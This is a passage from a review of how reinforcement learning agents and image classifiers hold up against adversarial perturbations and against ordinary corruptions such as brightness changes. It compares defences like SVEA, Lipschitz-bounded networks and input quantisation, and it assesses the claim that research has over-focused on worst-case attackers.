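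Hansen and colleagues tested SVEA on the DMControl Generalization Benchmark, in which agents control simulated bodies from camera images. An agent trains in one fixed setting and then faces random colours or a video playing in the background. The table shows average returns over five tasks, out of a maximum of 1,000.

| Method | Random colours | Video backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| RAD | 568 | 521 |
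| DrQ | 603 | 578 |
| SVEA with random convolution | 895 | 687 |
| SVEA with random overlay | 889 | 848 |

Random convolution changes the frame's colours and textures by passing it through a filter with random weights. Random overlay blends the frame with an unrelated picture. Protection depends partly on how closely the training changes resemble those in the test. Random convolution, for example, worked well against new colours but much less well against new backgrounds. Every agent in the table trained with some augmentation, so the results don't show how much SVEA gains over standard training.

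The Distracting Control Suite is harder, because the camera position, colours and background keep changing during an episode. SVEA did 42 percent better than DrQ when these changes were mild, and its returns fell more slowly as the changes became larger.

In another test, a simulated robot arm had to push a cube to a target under new lighting, colours, backgrounds and camera positions. DrQ succeeded 76 percent of the time in the training setting and 26 percent in the new ones, while SVEA succeeded 72 and 48 percent of the time. DrQ with random convolution but without SVEA's changes succeeded only 13 percent of the time even in the training setting.

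These tests change lighting and colour, so they are more relevant to ordinary corruptions than most work on robust agents is. But the main experiments include no attacks, so they don't show whether an SVEA agent is harder to attack than a standard one.

### Limiting how fast the output can change

A network can also be insensitive to small changes by design. Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2024), in *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks*, build policies $f$ that satisfy

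$$\|f(x_1) - f(x_2)\|_2 \le L\, \|x_1 - x_2\|_2$$

for every pair of inputs. The number $L$ is a *Lipschitz bound*. With $L = 10$, an image change of $\ell_2$ length 0.1 can move the list of action scores by a distance of at most 1. The lead of one action over another can then shrink by at most $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41, so the preferred action stays the same wherever its lead is larger than that. This holds for every image and every direction of change, whatever data the agent trained on.

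The team obtains the bound by building each layer so that it never increases the distance between two inputs, then scaling the whole network by $L$. The simplest way to build such layers, spectral normalisation, divides each layer's weights by the largest factor by which they can stretch an input. This tends to make the network far less sensitive than $L$ allows, because the direction one layer stretches most is rarely the one the next layer stretches most. The "Sandwich" layer uses a tighter bound that also accounts for the activation functions between the weights, so the network can learn a wider range of functions.

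The team trained Pong agents with PPO and increased each disturbance until the agent lost the game. The table shows the average disturbance size at which the agent lost, over four trained networks and 20 games. The sizes appear to be in grey levels.

| Network | Clean score | Random noise | $\ell_2$ attack | $\ell_\infty$ attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 20.1 | 18.7 | 19.5 | 0.38 |
| Spectral normalisation, $L=100$ | 14.8 | 21.5 | 21.3 | 0.49 |
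| Sandwich, $L=100$ | 20.2 | 20.1 | 43.3 | 0.63 |
| Sandwich, $L=20$ | 20.2 | 30.8 | 99.2 | 1.53 |
| Sandwich, $L=10$ | 19.5 | 35.0 | over 200 | 2.08 |
| Sandwich, $L=5$ | 17.5 | 33.4 | 183 | 2.01 |

Compared with the standard agent, the Sandwich agent with $L=10$ withstood noise almost twice as strong and $\ell_\infty$ attacks more than five times as strong. This is good evidence that robustness to attacks and robustness to noise can improve together in an agent that plays from images. A smaller bound of $L=5$ lowered the clean score and gave no further protection, though Barbara and colleagues note that those networks may have needed more training.

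The type of layer strongly affects performance. With $L=20$ and no disturbance, agents with spectral normalisation scored −18.7, while agents with Sandwich layers scored 20.2.

At $L=100$, agents with a third type of layer, the Cayley layer, withstood $\ell_\infty$ attacks twice as strong as the standard agents did, but lost under slightly weaker noise (17.1 compared with 18.7 for the standard agents). The difference in noise is small enough to be chance, but the result shows why a study needs to measure robustness to both attacks and noise.

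The bound can't explain the resistance to noise. If each pixel changes by a random amount between −35 and 35, the change to a single 84×84 frame has an $\ell_2$ length of about 1,700, far larger than the attacks that defeated most of these agents. The agents cope with noise partly because random changes mostly cancel. Brightness changes don't cancel, and brightening one frame by only 3 grey levels is an $\ell_2$ change of 252, so even the best result in the table is weak evidence of how these agents would cope with the brightness changes in Korkmaz's test. Barbara and colleagues didn't test brightness, blur or compression, and they included no adversarially trained agent for comparison.

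They also tested the policies on a simulated pendulum that the agent has to swing up and balance. A Sandwich policy with $L=4$ kept it upright when observations arrived 0.1 seconds late, and also under a small attack, while the standard policy failed in both cases. Without a disturbance, the two policies earned almost the same return (−157 and −153). At $L=3$ performance dropped, probably because the best policy has to reverse its push abruptly and a very smooth network can't.

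### Rounding or cleaning the input

Another option is to remove the disturbance before the policy receives the observation. Luu, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Perturbed States for Transformed Input-robust Reinforcement Learning*, tested three ways to do this on simulated robots, whose observations are lists of numbers:

- **Rounding** moves each number to the nearest of a set of evenly spaced values.
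- **Vector quantisation** replaces the whole observation with the most similar entry in a learned collection of up to 500,000 typical ones.
- **A denoiser** is a second network that tries to reconstruct the clean observation from the perturbed one.

For a sufficiently smooth policy, the loss under attack is provably at most proportional to the largest distance between the transformed clean observation and the transformed perturbed one. If the two are the same, the attack has no effect. For example, when readings are rounded to the nearest 0.1, a reading of 0.52 becomes 0.5 even if an attacker changes it by 0.02. But near a rounding boundary, a small change can grow: changing 0.54 to 0.56 moves the rounded value from 0.5 to 0.6.

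The table compares these methods with standard SAC and with SAC plus the penalty of Zhang and colleagues, a form of adversarial training. Each cell lists the return without a disturbance, under random noise within the attack radius, and under PA-AD, the attacker that plans ahead. PA-AD has full access to the policy and the transformation.

| Agent | Ant | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SAC | 6,859 / 5,637 / −962 | 3,476 / 2,967 / 1,028 | 6,242 / 6,067 / 1,782 |
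| Rounding | 6,543 / 5,445 / 719 | 3,516 / 3,015 / 1,521 | 6,266 / 6,243 / 4,019 |
| Vector quantisation | 4,785 / 4,737 / 4,103 | 3,253 / 3,123 / 2,634 | 5,455 / 5,298 / 5,193 |
| Variational denoiser | 5,957 / 5,034 / −150 | 3,189 / 2,914 / 1,097 | 6,184 / 5,704 / 3,143 |
| Adversarial training | 6,626 / 5,263 / 1,021 | 3,652 / 3,522 / 2,504 | 5,895 / 5,884 / 4,505 |

In the last row, the adversarially trained agents earned 4,890 under random noise, averaged over the three robots, the same as the standard agents. Under PA-AD, they earned 2,677, compared with 616 for the standard agents. On average, the penalty greatly improved performance under attack without reducing it under noise, so these results don't show the claimed trade-off. However, the noise was no larger than the changes the penalty covers, so the results don't rule out a weakness to larger changes.

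With vector quantisation, whether there is a trade-off can depend on how robustness is measured. On Ant, the agent using it earned less under random noise than the standard agent did, but noise reduced its return by only 1 percent, compared with 18 percent for the standard agent. It earned less in noise because its clean return was already lower, probably because the replacement observations leave out useful detail.

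Rounding may be less robust than its scores suggest. For Hopper and Walker2d, the spacing was twice the attack radius, so an attacker could push almost any reading across a boundary. Part of the protection must therefore come from something else. Rounded output stays flat and then jumps, which leaves most attacks without a useful gradient to follow, but a better attack might get around this. On the simulated pendulum task, two gradient attacks left the rounding agent with 934 and 946 of 1,000 points, while PA-AD left it with 223, close to the standard agent's 188.

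The denoiser also protected the agent less when the attacker could use it to compute the attack. On Ant, the agent's return under PA-AD fell from 1,646 to −150.

Luu and colleagues trained their agents with rounding or quantisation from the start. That may be why these transformations did much less harm than the filters in RoAd-RL, which were added after training. Vector quantisation doubled the training time on Ant, and the team thinks it requires too much computation for Atari images. The results therefore provide little evidence about blur or compression.

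### Aiming between the average and the worst case

Training doesn't have to target either the average change or the single worst one. Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, propose a family of objectives for classifiers. If $\ell(\delta)$ is the network's loss under a change $\delta$ drawn from some distribution, they measure

$$\Big(\mathbb E_{\delta}\big[\ell(\delta)^q\big]\Big)^{1/q}.$$

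With $q=1$, this measure is the average loss. As $q$ grows, the largest losses count for more, and in the limit only the largest counts. Suppose there are 100 equally likely corruptions, and the loss is 1 under 99 of them and 10 under the other. The measure is 1.09 for $q=1$, 1.41 for $q=2$, 6.31 for $q=10$ and 10 in the limit.

This is difficult to estimate from samples because twenty random draws from the 100 corruptions would miss the harmful one about 82 percent of the time. Rice and colleagues therefore use a sampling method that gradually concentrates on changes with a high loss. The formula doesn't require small pixel changes, so it would work equally well for a distribution of blurs or brightness levels.

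In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) instead aim for a low loss on all but a chosen share $\rho$ of the changes. In the example, $\rho = 0.01$ would exclude the one harmful corruption, so the highest remaining loss would be 1. This loss is hard to minimise directly, so they train by minimising the average loss over the worst share $\rho$ of the changes. With $\rho = 0.05$, this is the average over the five worst corruptions, $(10+1+1+1+1)/5 = 2.8$.

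Several methods were compared on CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8 grey levels per pixel. The last column shows the share of images that the network classifies correctly under at least 99 percent of random changes.

| Training | Clean | Random changes | Attack | Correct under 99% of changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.4% | 91.3% | 1.3% | 79.2% |
| Random changes | 94.2% | 91.2% | 1.1% | 79.2% |
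| Adversarial (projected gradient descent) | 84.4% | 84.2% | 47.1% | 82.3% |
| Rice and colleagues' method | 85.1% | 84.4% | 3.2% | 74.8% |
| Robey and colleagues' method | 93.8% | 93.8% | 0.7% | 88.6% |

Robey and colleagues' method performs best against random changes and worst under attack. A network can handle almost every change within the allowed range and still fail under nearly every attack. Random pixel changes mostly cancel each other out, so excluding 1 percent of the possible changes is enough to exclude the attacks.

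The team also shows this in theory, using a simple model with two classes of Gaussian data. As the number of dimensions $d$ grows, the gap between the error rate for robustness to *most* changes and the best possible clean error rate shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt d$, but the gap for robustness to *all* changes doesn't disappear.

The method lets a designer balance the two goals, but it doesn't achieve both. Lowering $\rho$ raises accuracy under attack and lowers it on clean images. The experiments used random pixel changes rather than blur or compression, and they didn't include agents. Training classifiers against perceptually small changes is another compromise, but it still left them less accurate under fog and contrast changes than standard training did.

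### Switching between several policies

If no single policy is good at everything, an agent could keep several and learn which one works. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Worst-case Attacks*, train a small set of policies and pick one at random at the start of each episode. The probability $w(\pi)$ of picking policy $\pi$ depends on past returns:

$$w_{t+1}(\pi) \propto \exp\Big(\eta \sum_{i \le t} \hat R_i(\pi)\Big), \qquad \hat R_i(\pi) = \frac{R_i}{w_i(\pi)} \text{ if } \pi \text{ played episode } i, \text{ otherwise } 0.$$

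Here $R_i$ is the return in episode $i$, and $\eta$ sets how quickly the probabilities change. Dividing by $w_i(\pi)$ corrects for some policies being chosen less often. Suppose two policies have equal probabilities and $\eta = 0.1$. If the first is chosen and its return is 0.8 out of 1, its estimate is $0.8/0.5 = 1.6$, and its new probability is $e^{0.16}/(e^{0.16}+1)$, or 54 percent.

Training adds policies one at a time. Each new policy and an attacker train together to find a situation where the new policy does much better than any policy already in the set. This avoids filling the set with near copies of one cautious policy.

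Liu and colleagues compared a set of five policies with three kinds of adversarially trained agents on four simulated robots. Each table cell lists the return with no disturbance, under random noise, and under the PA-AD attack.

| Robot | WocaR | Five policies |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,616 / 3,633 / 2,579 | 3,652 / 3,653 / 2,896 |
| Walker2d | 4,156 / 4,244 / 2,722 | 6,319 / 6,309 / 5,803 |
| HalfCheetah | 6,032 / 5,969 / 4,269 | 7,095 / 6,297 / 4,411 |
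| Ant | 5,596 / 5,558 / 3,164 | 5,769 / 5,630 / 4,312 |

The set had the highest average return in 19 of the 20 comparisons, which also included two other attacks. The gain was large on Walker2d but within the variation between episodes on Hopper. The comparisons did not include a standard agent, so they show an improvement over other robust agents but not whether the set has a lower return than an agent with standard training.

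These returns also don't show that one policy can withstand both noise and attack, because a different member of the set may have played under each. Finding the best member can take up to 800 episodes. The theoretical guarantee over that period is weak, since with five policies the average return could fall short of the best member's by up to 20 percent of the highest possible return. In some games, a near-optimal set would need an enormous number of policies, although three were enough to beat the other agents under PA-AD here.

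This approach could be useful for ordinary corruptions, because the update depends only on returns, whatever lowered them. For example, a set with one standard and one adversarially trained Atari agent could learn to use the standard one when the screen is slightly brighter. Liu and colleagues tested the approach only on lists of sensor readings, so it is not yet known how well it would work with images. It would also suit a video game better than a car, since the agent learns which policy is bad by letting it fail.

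## Has the focus on worst-case attackers skewed which methods are built and adopted?

Researchers who propose robust agents test them mostly against attackers, and a review of computer vision research up to 2021 found a similar imbalance. This has probably left ordinary corruptions under-tested. It is much less clear that the focus on attackers has kept researchers from building better methods. The papers also contain very little information about whether robots and vehicles use adversarial training.

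### What Korkmaz claims

Korkmaz wrote in 2023 that heavy study of worst-case changes, without a clear account of its drawbacks, "might create bias on influencing future research directions". In the same paper, she wrote more firmly that from a security point of view the effort put into robust agents "has been misdirected". In 2026, she wrote more cautiously that a good deal of effort "might be misdirected" unless researchers know the real drawbacks of these methods. She also noted that the methods had earned spotlight and oral presentations at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. SA-DDQN received a NeurIPS spotlight in 2020, and CAR-DQN received an ICML oral presentation in 2024.

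These presentations show that reviewers valued the work, and they may well have drawn other researchers to the topic, but they aren't evidence that anyone gave up a more useful project. The same conferences also reward other work, including Korkmaz's. ICML accepted her 2024 paper on what SA-DDQN agents are sensitive to, and NeurIPS selected her 2025 paper on making reinforcement learning more efficient as a spotlight.

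The best evidence that adversarial training harms agents concerns moderate brightness changes and probably a single method, SA-DDQN. This is also too narrow a harm to justify calling the focus on worst-case attackers "misdirected", which would be fair if the training had made agents weaker against everything except computed attacks. Building an agent that resists attacks but has one serious weakness is not a wasted effort, although its developers should have looked for the weakness.

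### How much robustness research is about attackers?

The best count comes from Drenkow, Sani and colleagues' *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision* (2021). They searched a large database of engineering papers from January 2012 to July 2021, using terms for robustness, computer vision and deep learning. They kept papers that tried to improve or measure robustness to ordinary image changes and excluded those that dealt only with attackers.

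Drenkow and colleagues kept 53 papers about ordinary changes to images. Nearly half of the papers they excluded dealt only with attackers, even though the search terms didn't mention attacks. They conclude that attackers received a disproportionate share of attention.

The true imbalance could be larger or smaller. A search for words such as "adversarial" would have found more papers on attacks. But the team left out papers without peer review, and researchers who study ordinary changes under another name, such as adaptation to new domains, may not use the word "robust". The attention to attackers also did not stop the number of papers on ordinary corruptions from rising steadily over the period.

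The 53 papers also covered the sources of corruption unevenly. Twenty-five focused on the sensor (for example, noise or motion blur), nine on the environment (such as lighting and rain), and seven on processing steps such as compression. Another 13 combined all three. Compression therefore received little attention even from researchers who weren't interested in attackers, so the focus on attackers can't be the only reason for the gap.

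Researchers may focus on attacks partly because they are easier to define than ordinary corruptions. A paper on attacks can state a perturbation radius and measure accuracy within it, and the next paper can try to beat that number. Drenkow and colleagues found that formal definitions of robustness were largely absent from the 53 papers. The usual measures also give every corruption the same weight, although light rain is far more common than a broken sensor. A researcher who wants a clear result might therefore choose attacks without believing that attackers are the greater danger.

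The review covers vision systems, mostly image classifiers, so its proportions may not hold for agents. Research on robust agents is also hard to count because "robust reinforcement learning" can refer to several problems. Zhang and Chen warn that some researchers use the term for robustness to changes in the environment itself, such as a heavier robot, rather than in what the agent observes. Nakanishi and colleagues describe a long line of such work, along with studies of disturbed actions and rewards, but call errors in observations an "underexplored" challenge.

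Researchers often call their own topic underexplored, so this is weak evidence about the size of the field. But it shows that attacks on images are only one part of robust reinforcement learning. Korkmaz's claim is more plausible for that part than for the whole field. Nakanishi and colleagues report that most related work on image attacks assumes the same $\ell_\infty$ ball, citing six papers, including those that introduced SA-DDQN, RADIAL and WocaR.

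### What do papers on robust agents test?

Zhang and colleagues set out to address ordinary sensor errors as well as attackers, and they begin with the errors. Their main example is a car that relies on satellite positioning and can drive into a wall if it plans its route from a slightly wrong position. The attacker in their theory can represent the worst measurement error that might occur, and the set of changes it may make can differ from task to task.

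This works well for the car. If its position readings are never wrong by more than five metres, the allowed set is every position within five metres of the true one, and an agent that copes with the worst of them also copes with every ordinary error. It works badly for a camera if the set allows changes of at most one grey level per pixel, because ordinary changes in lighting are much larger. The choice of a small $\ell_\infty$ ball therefore excludes ordinary corruptions, not the theory itself.

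The table summarises what the researchers tested. The last column lists changes that don't depend on the agent.

| Work | Tasks | Attack radius | Attacks or worst-case tests | Ordinary changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-DDQN, Zhang and colleagues | Ten tasks, including four Atari games | 1/255 in Atari | Projected gradient descent in Atari, other strong attacks on simulated robots | None in the main Atari comparison |
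| RADIAL, Oikarinen and colleagues | The same four Atari games, ProcGen, simulated robots | Up to 5/255 in Atari | Projected gradient descent, greedy worst-case reward | New levels in ProcGen |
| CAR-DQN, Li and colleagues | The same four Atari games | Includes 1/255 | Includes projected gradient descent | None in the main Atari comparison |
| RoAd-RL, Mohan and colleagues | Moon landing and motorway driving | Up to 0.05 | Fast gradient, projected gradient, and an attack on a few chosen inputs | None in the main comparison |

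The tests have become harder over the years but not much broader. The WocaR tests added PA-AD, the attacker that plans ahead, but neither they nor the 2025 extension of CAR-DQN added ordinary corruptions to the main Atari comparison.

This is the best-supported part of Korkmaz's argument. Oikarinen and colleagues knew about the gap, since they left realistic changes in contrast and brightness to future work. Korkmaz published a warning with measurements in 2023, yet CAR-DQN in 2024 and its extension in 2025 used much the same kind of test, although adding brightness changes would have taken little effort.

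New benchmarks could either widen robustness tests or entrench the focus on attackers. Mohan and colleagues complain that most studies use their own software, with different attack settings, radii and measures, which makes their results hard to compare. Gu and colleagues similarly criticised narrow, one-off tests when they introduced Robust Gymnasium. RoAd-RL standardises tests against attackers, and its three built-in attacks all use the agent's gradients. If many researchers adopt it as it is, ordinary corruptions may stay out of the standard comparison.

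Researchers could use the RoAd-RL library to test every defence it contains against an ordinary corruption, such as a brightness change, with almost no extra work. In RoAd-RL, an attack is a function that takes an observation and returns an altered one. The function can use the agent's policy but doesn't have to, so a brightness change would fit the same interface.

### Are the attackers realistic?

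The wider critique predates Korkmaz's. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argued that papers on defences had mostly studied toy problems with no link to a real security threat. They found that more than fifty papers used the same rules, in which the attacker receives a randomly chosen input, may change it by at most $\varepsilon$ in some $\ell_p$ norm, and wins if the classifier makes a mistake.

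To find out whether any real attacker has to follow such rules, they sorted attackers by what they can submit:

| What the attacker can submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with a change nobody could detect | No convincing example |
| A given input with any change that keeps its content | An illegal stream of a boxing match, cropped to escape a copyright filter |
| Anything that looks genuine | A disguise that gets a banned person past face recognition and guards |
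| Anything that carries a certain content | Spam or malware |
| Anything at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

Gilmer and colleagues describe a pirate who streams a boxing match and alters the video to evade copyright detection. Viewers don't mind a cropped picture, so the pirate has no reason to keep the change small. Most of the other attackers in the paper have even more freedom. The standard rules, which allow only small changes to an image, come closest to the category in which the altered image must be indistinguishable from the original. That is the only category for which Gilmer and colleagues found no convincing case.

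Their best-known example is the stop sign. Many papers mention an attacker who alters a sign slightly so that a self-driving car misreads it. The attacker could more easily cover the sign with a bag or knock it over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works on every car. Signs also blow over in the wind, so a car has to cope with a missing sign anyway. A classifier that resists tiny changes but misreads more ordinary signs would not obviously make the car safer.

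The critique applies at least as strongly to agents that play from images. Korkmaz notes that the usual attacker needs access to the agent's observations, knowledge of how it was trained, and enough computing power to alter those observations in real time. Such an attacker could often replace the whole frame. Limiting changes to one grey level per pixel makes sense only if a person or a detector is watching the frames, and the Atari papers include neither.

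In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that attackers may have little financial reason to make self-driving cars crash, and that $\ell_p$ limits don't match real threats well. But they list systems with real opponents, such as spam filters, malware detectors and ad blockers. Gilmer and colleagues agree about spam and malware, so the two groups mainly disagree about whether research on small perturbations helps against such attackers.

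Carlini and colleagues consider the small-change problem a useful exercise because an agent that can't withstand a tiny change will almost certainly fail against an attacker with more freedom. This reasoning holds whenever the freer attacker can also make the tiny change. It doesn't carry over to ordinary corruptions, because no one chooses them to do the most harm. Korkmaz's standard agent, for example, coped with brightness changes much larger than the attacks that usually ruin such agents' performance.

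### Errors that need no attack

A defence can also make a system easier to fool. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unmodified inputs until the system gets one wrong. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier discussed earlier misclassified 12.7 percent of clean images, compared with 3.7 percent for the standard one. An attacker would therefore need about 8 attempts on average to find an error in the adversarially trained classifier and 27 in the standard one.

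Ian Goodfellow, who helped introduce the fast gradient sign method, is an author of both Gilmer's paper and Carlini's. In a passage of Gilmer's paper, he disagrees with his co-authors about how to weigh such errors. An attacker can exploit an error that is easy to find and repeat, even if it occurs in a negligible share of all possible images. He therefore proposes weighting accuracy with and without an attack by how often each situation is likely to occur in use. In one comparison that the paper reproduces from earlier work, a defence was worth using only if attackers were present at least 7.1 percent of the time.

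The same calculation works for Atari agents. Let $L$ be the score that adversarial training costs on clean frames, and $G$ the score it gains under attack. It raises the average score if the share of games with an attack is greater than

$$p = \frac{L}{L+G}.$$

In Freeway, standard training scored 33.9 on clean frames and 0 under attack. SA-DDQN scored 30.0 in both cases, so $L$ is 3.9, $G$ is 30.0 and $p$ is 11.5 percent. RADIAL lost only 0.7 points on clean frames and gained 33.4 under attack, which lowers $p$ to about 2 percent. Attacks probably occur less than 2 percent of the time for a game on a private computer, but they may occur more often for a system that criminals can profit from fooling.

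Brightness changes can greatly affect whether adversarial training is worth using. Suppose, as in Korkmaz's test, that a moderate brightness change ruins the adversarially trained agent's performance but does not harm the standard agent's, while an attack does the opposite. If the two agents score equally well on clean frames, adversarial training is the better choice only if attacks are more common than such brightness changes. An outdoor camera is exposed to changes in light every day. The papers on these methods do not allow this comparison because they report the effect of attacks but not of brightness changes.

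An average can be the wrong basis for a decision, though, because one crash can matter more than thousands of slightly slower journeys. This is the main reason to study the worst case even where nobody expects an attack.

### Failures that random tests miss

Carlini and colleagues illustrate this with a system that fails once in a billion cases. If its developers test it on a million random cases, the chance that they see at least one failure is

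$$1 - (1 - 10^{-9})^{10^6} \approx 0.001,$$

or about 0.1 percent. They would need about three billion cases for a 95 percent chance. Yet such failures would matter in use. A camera that records 30 frames per second produces a billion frames in a little over a year, and a thousand cars with one camera each would together produce that many in about nine hours.

A search for the worst case can find such a failure directly. Carlini and colleagues argue that if a strong attacker who knows the whole system can't make it fail, that is strong evidence that it won't fail by chance. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) makes the same case for self-driving cars, which researchers may want to test in adversarial situations even if they don't expect anyone to cause a crash. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) applies the argument to language models,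 but notes that a failed attack may have missed a harmful input.

The argument justifies looking for the worst case, but it doesn't establish which changes to search. A search that stays within one grey level of each frame can find a one-in-a-billion failure in that range, but it would miss the brightness offset of 3.1 at which Korkmaz's adversarially trained agent collapsed.

Researchers could instead search for the worst case among ordinary corruptions, the changes that cameras actually produce. A brightness change varies only one number, so testing every whole offset from −40 to 40 would take 81 settings. Combining brightness with contrast, blur and rotation would take more runs, but probably far fewer than searching over 7,056 separate pixels. Worst-case testing is therefore compatible with an interest in ordinary corruptions, and Korkmaz's results are evidence more against the usual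 choice of image changes than against worst-case testing itself.

Carlini and colleagues also argue for precise limits because a claim that an agent is "robust" can't be proved wrong without a statement of which changes the agent should withstand. Drenkow and colleagues found that research on ordinary corruptions often lacks such a statement. Korkmaz partly avoids the problem by listing her test settings, but she doesn't say how large a brightness change a good agent should tolerate.

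### Has the focus displaced better methods?

The focus on worst-case attackers could plausibly have skewed which methods are built and adopted. Gilmer and colleagues write that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy meant small-norm attacks as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped that its solutions would also work on other problems. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) defends a similar approach, treating robustness to small changes as a simpler stand-in for good worst-case behaviour in general. But the best solutions mostly trained directly for robustness to small changes, and Gilmer and colleagues report that they don't seem to work against other kinds of attack.

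They tested this on the MNIST digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues, which no one had yet broken under the attack rules it was designed for. When an attacker could change the background freely but had to leave the digit intact, the classifier got every image wrong. Drawing a line across the image in a random direction caused an error after a median of six attempts. A random line doesn't depend on the network and resembles a scratch on a lens, so this result is relevant to ordinary corruptions. However, they report no results for a standard network, so we can't tell whether adversarial training made the problem worse or only failed to solve it.

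Some effort was clearly wasted. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 defences that later work showed to be weaker than first reported. These defences failed at their own goal of resisting worst-case attacks, and the original tests did not reveal this because the attacks they used were too weak. Stronger attacks were the remedy for this problem, which is different from neglecting blur or brightness. A defence trained against a weak attack may look successful for the same reason, so harder tests for agents, such as PA-AD, were real progress.

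None of these papers provides evidence that researchers would have built something else without the focus on worst-case attackers, so they don't show that this focus displaced better methods. Some facts count against that idea. RAD, DrQ and SVEA, which train agents on randomly altered images, appeared in the same years as SA-DDQN and RADIAL, so the interest in attackers didn't prevent work on the main alternative. Recent studies also test missing sensor readings, pop-ups and changes of screen resolution.

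The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that researchers developed defences against attackers and methods for ordinary visual changes side by side but seldom tested either on the other's problem. The main SVEA experiments, for example, include no attacks. As a result, few researchers have measured whether there is a trade-off between the two. Both groups tend to test only one kind of change, so a focus on attackers can't be the only reason for this gap.

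### Do robots and vehicles use these methods?

Korkmaz's claim is about research and doesn't cover whether companies use adversarially trained agents. The agents' weakness to changes in brightness could do harm outside a game only if companies use them.

These papers give only indirect evidence of adoption. The 2025 paper by Nakanishi and colleagues has four authors, two of whom work at Honda R&D. This shows that a car maker is interested in robust agents, but not that any Honda product uses the method. Mohan and colleagues call adversarial training one of the most widely adopted defences, but they are referring to research on attacks and defences, and they give no figures on products.

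Gilmer and colleagues wrote in 2018 that they knew of no applied work that used the standard rules to secure a real system and also examined who might attack it. The remark is now eight years old and concerned classifiers, but it is still a reason not to assume that methods with many papers have many users.

A robot maker has reason to hesitate over adversarial training because it can lower ordinary performance, as Lechner and colleagues found with their robot, and because training an agent and an attacker in turn takes extra interaction with the environment. The company can instead randomly vary lighting, camera position and friction in its simulator, which requires no attacks and directly covers changes it expects. This makes randomised simulation and data augmentation the more natural choice for many robots, but it isn't evidence of what companies chose.

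The answer may also differ between products. A warehouse robot faces few attackers but a lot of dust, glare and worn-out lamps. People probe a content filter every day, so some loss of accuracy on ordinary images may be worth accepting in exchange for resisting attacks. The published Atari comparisons would provide the kind of test needed for the filter but not for the robot, and only for attackers who keep their changes very small.
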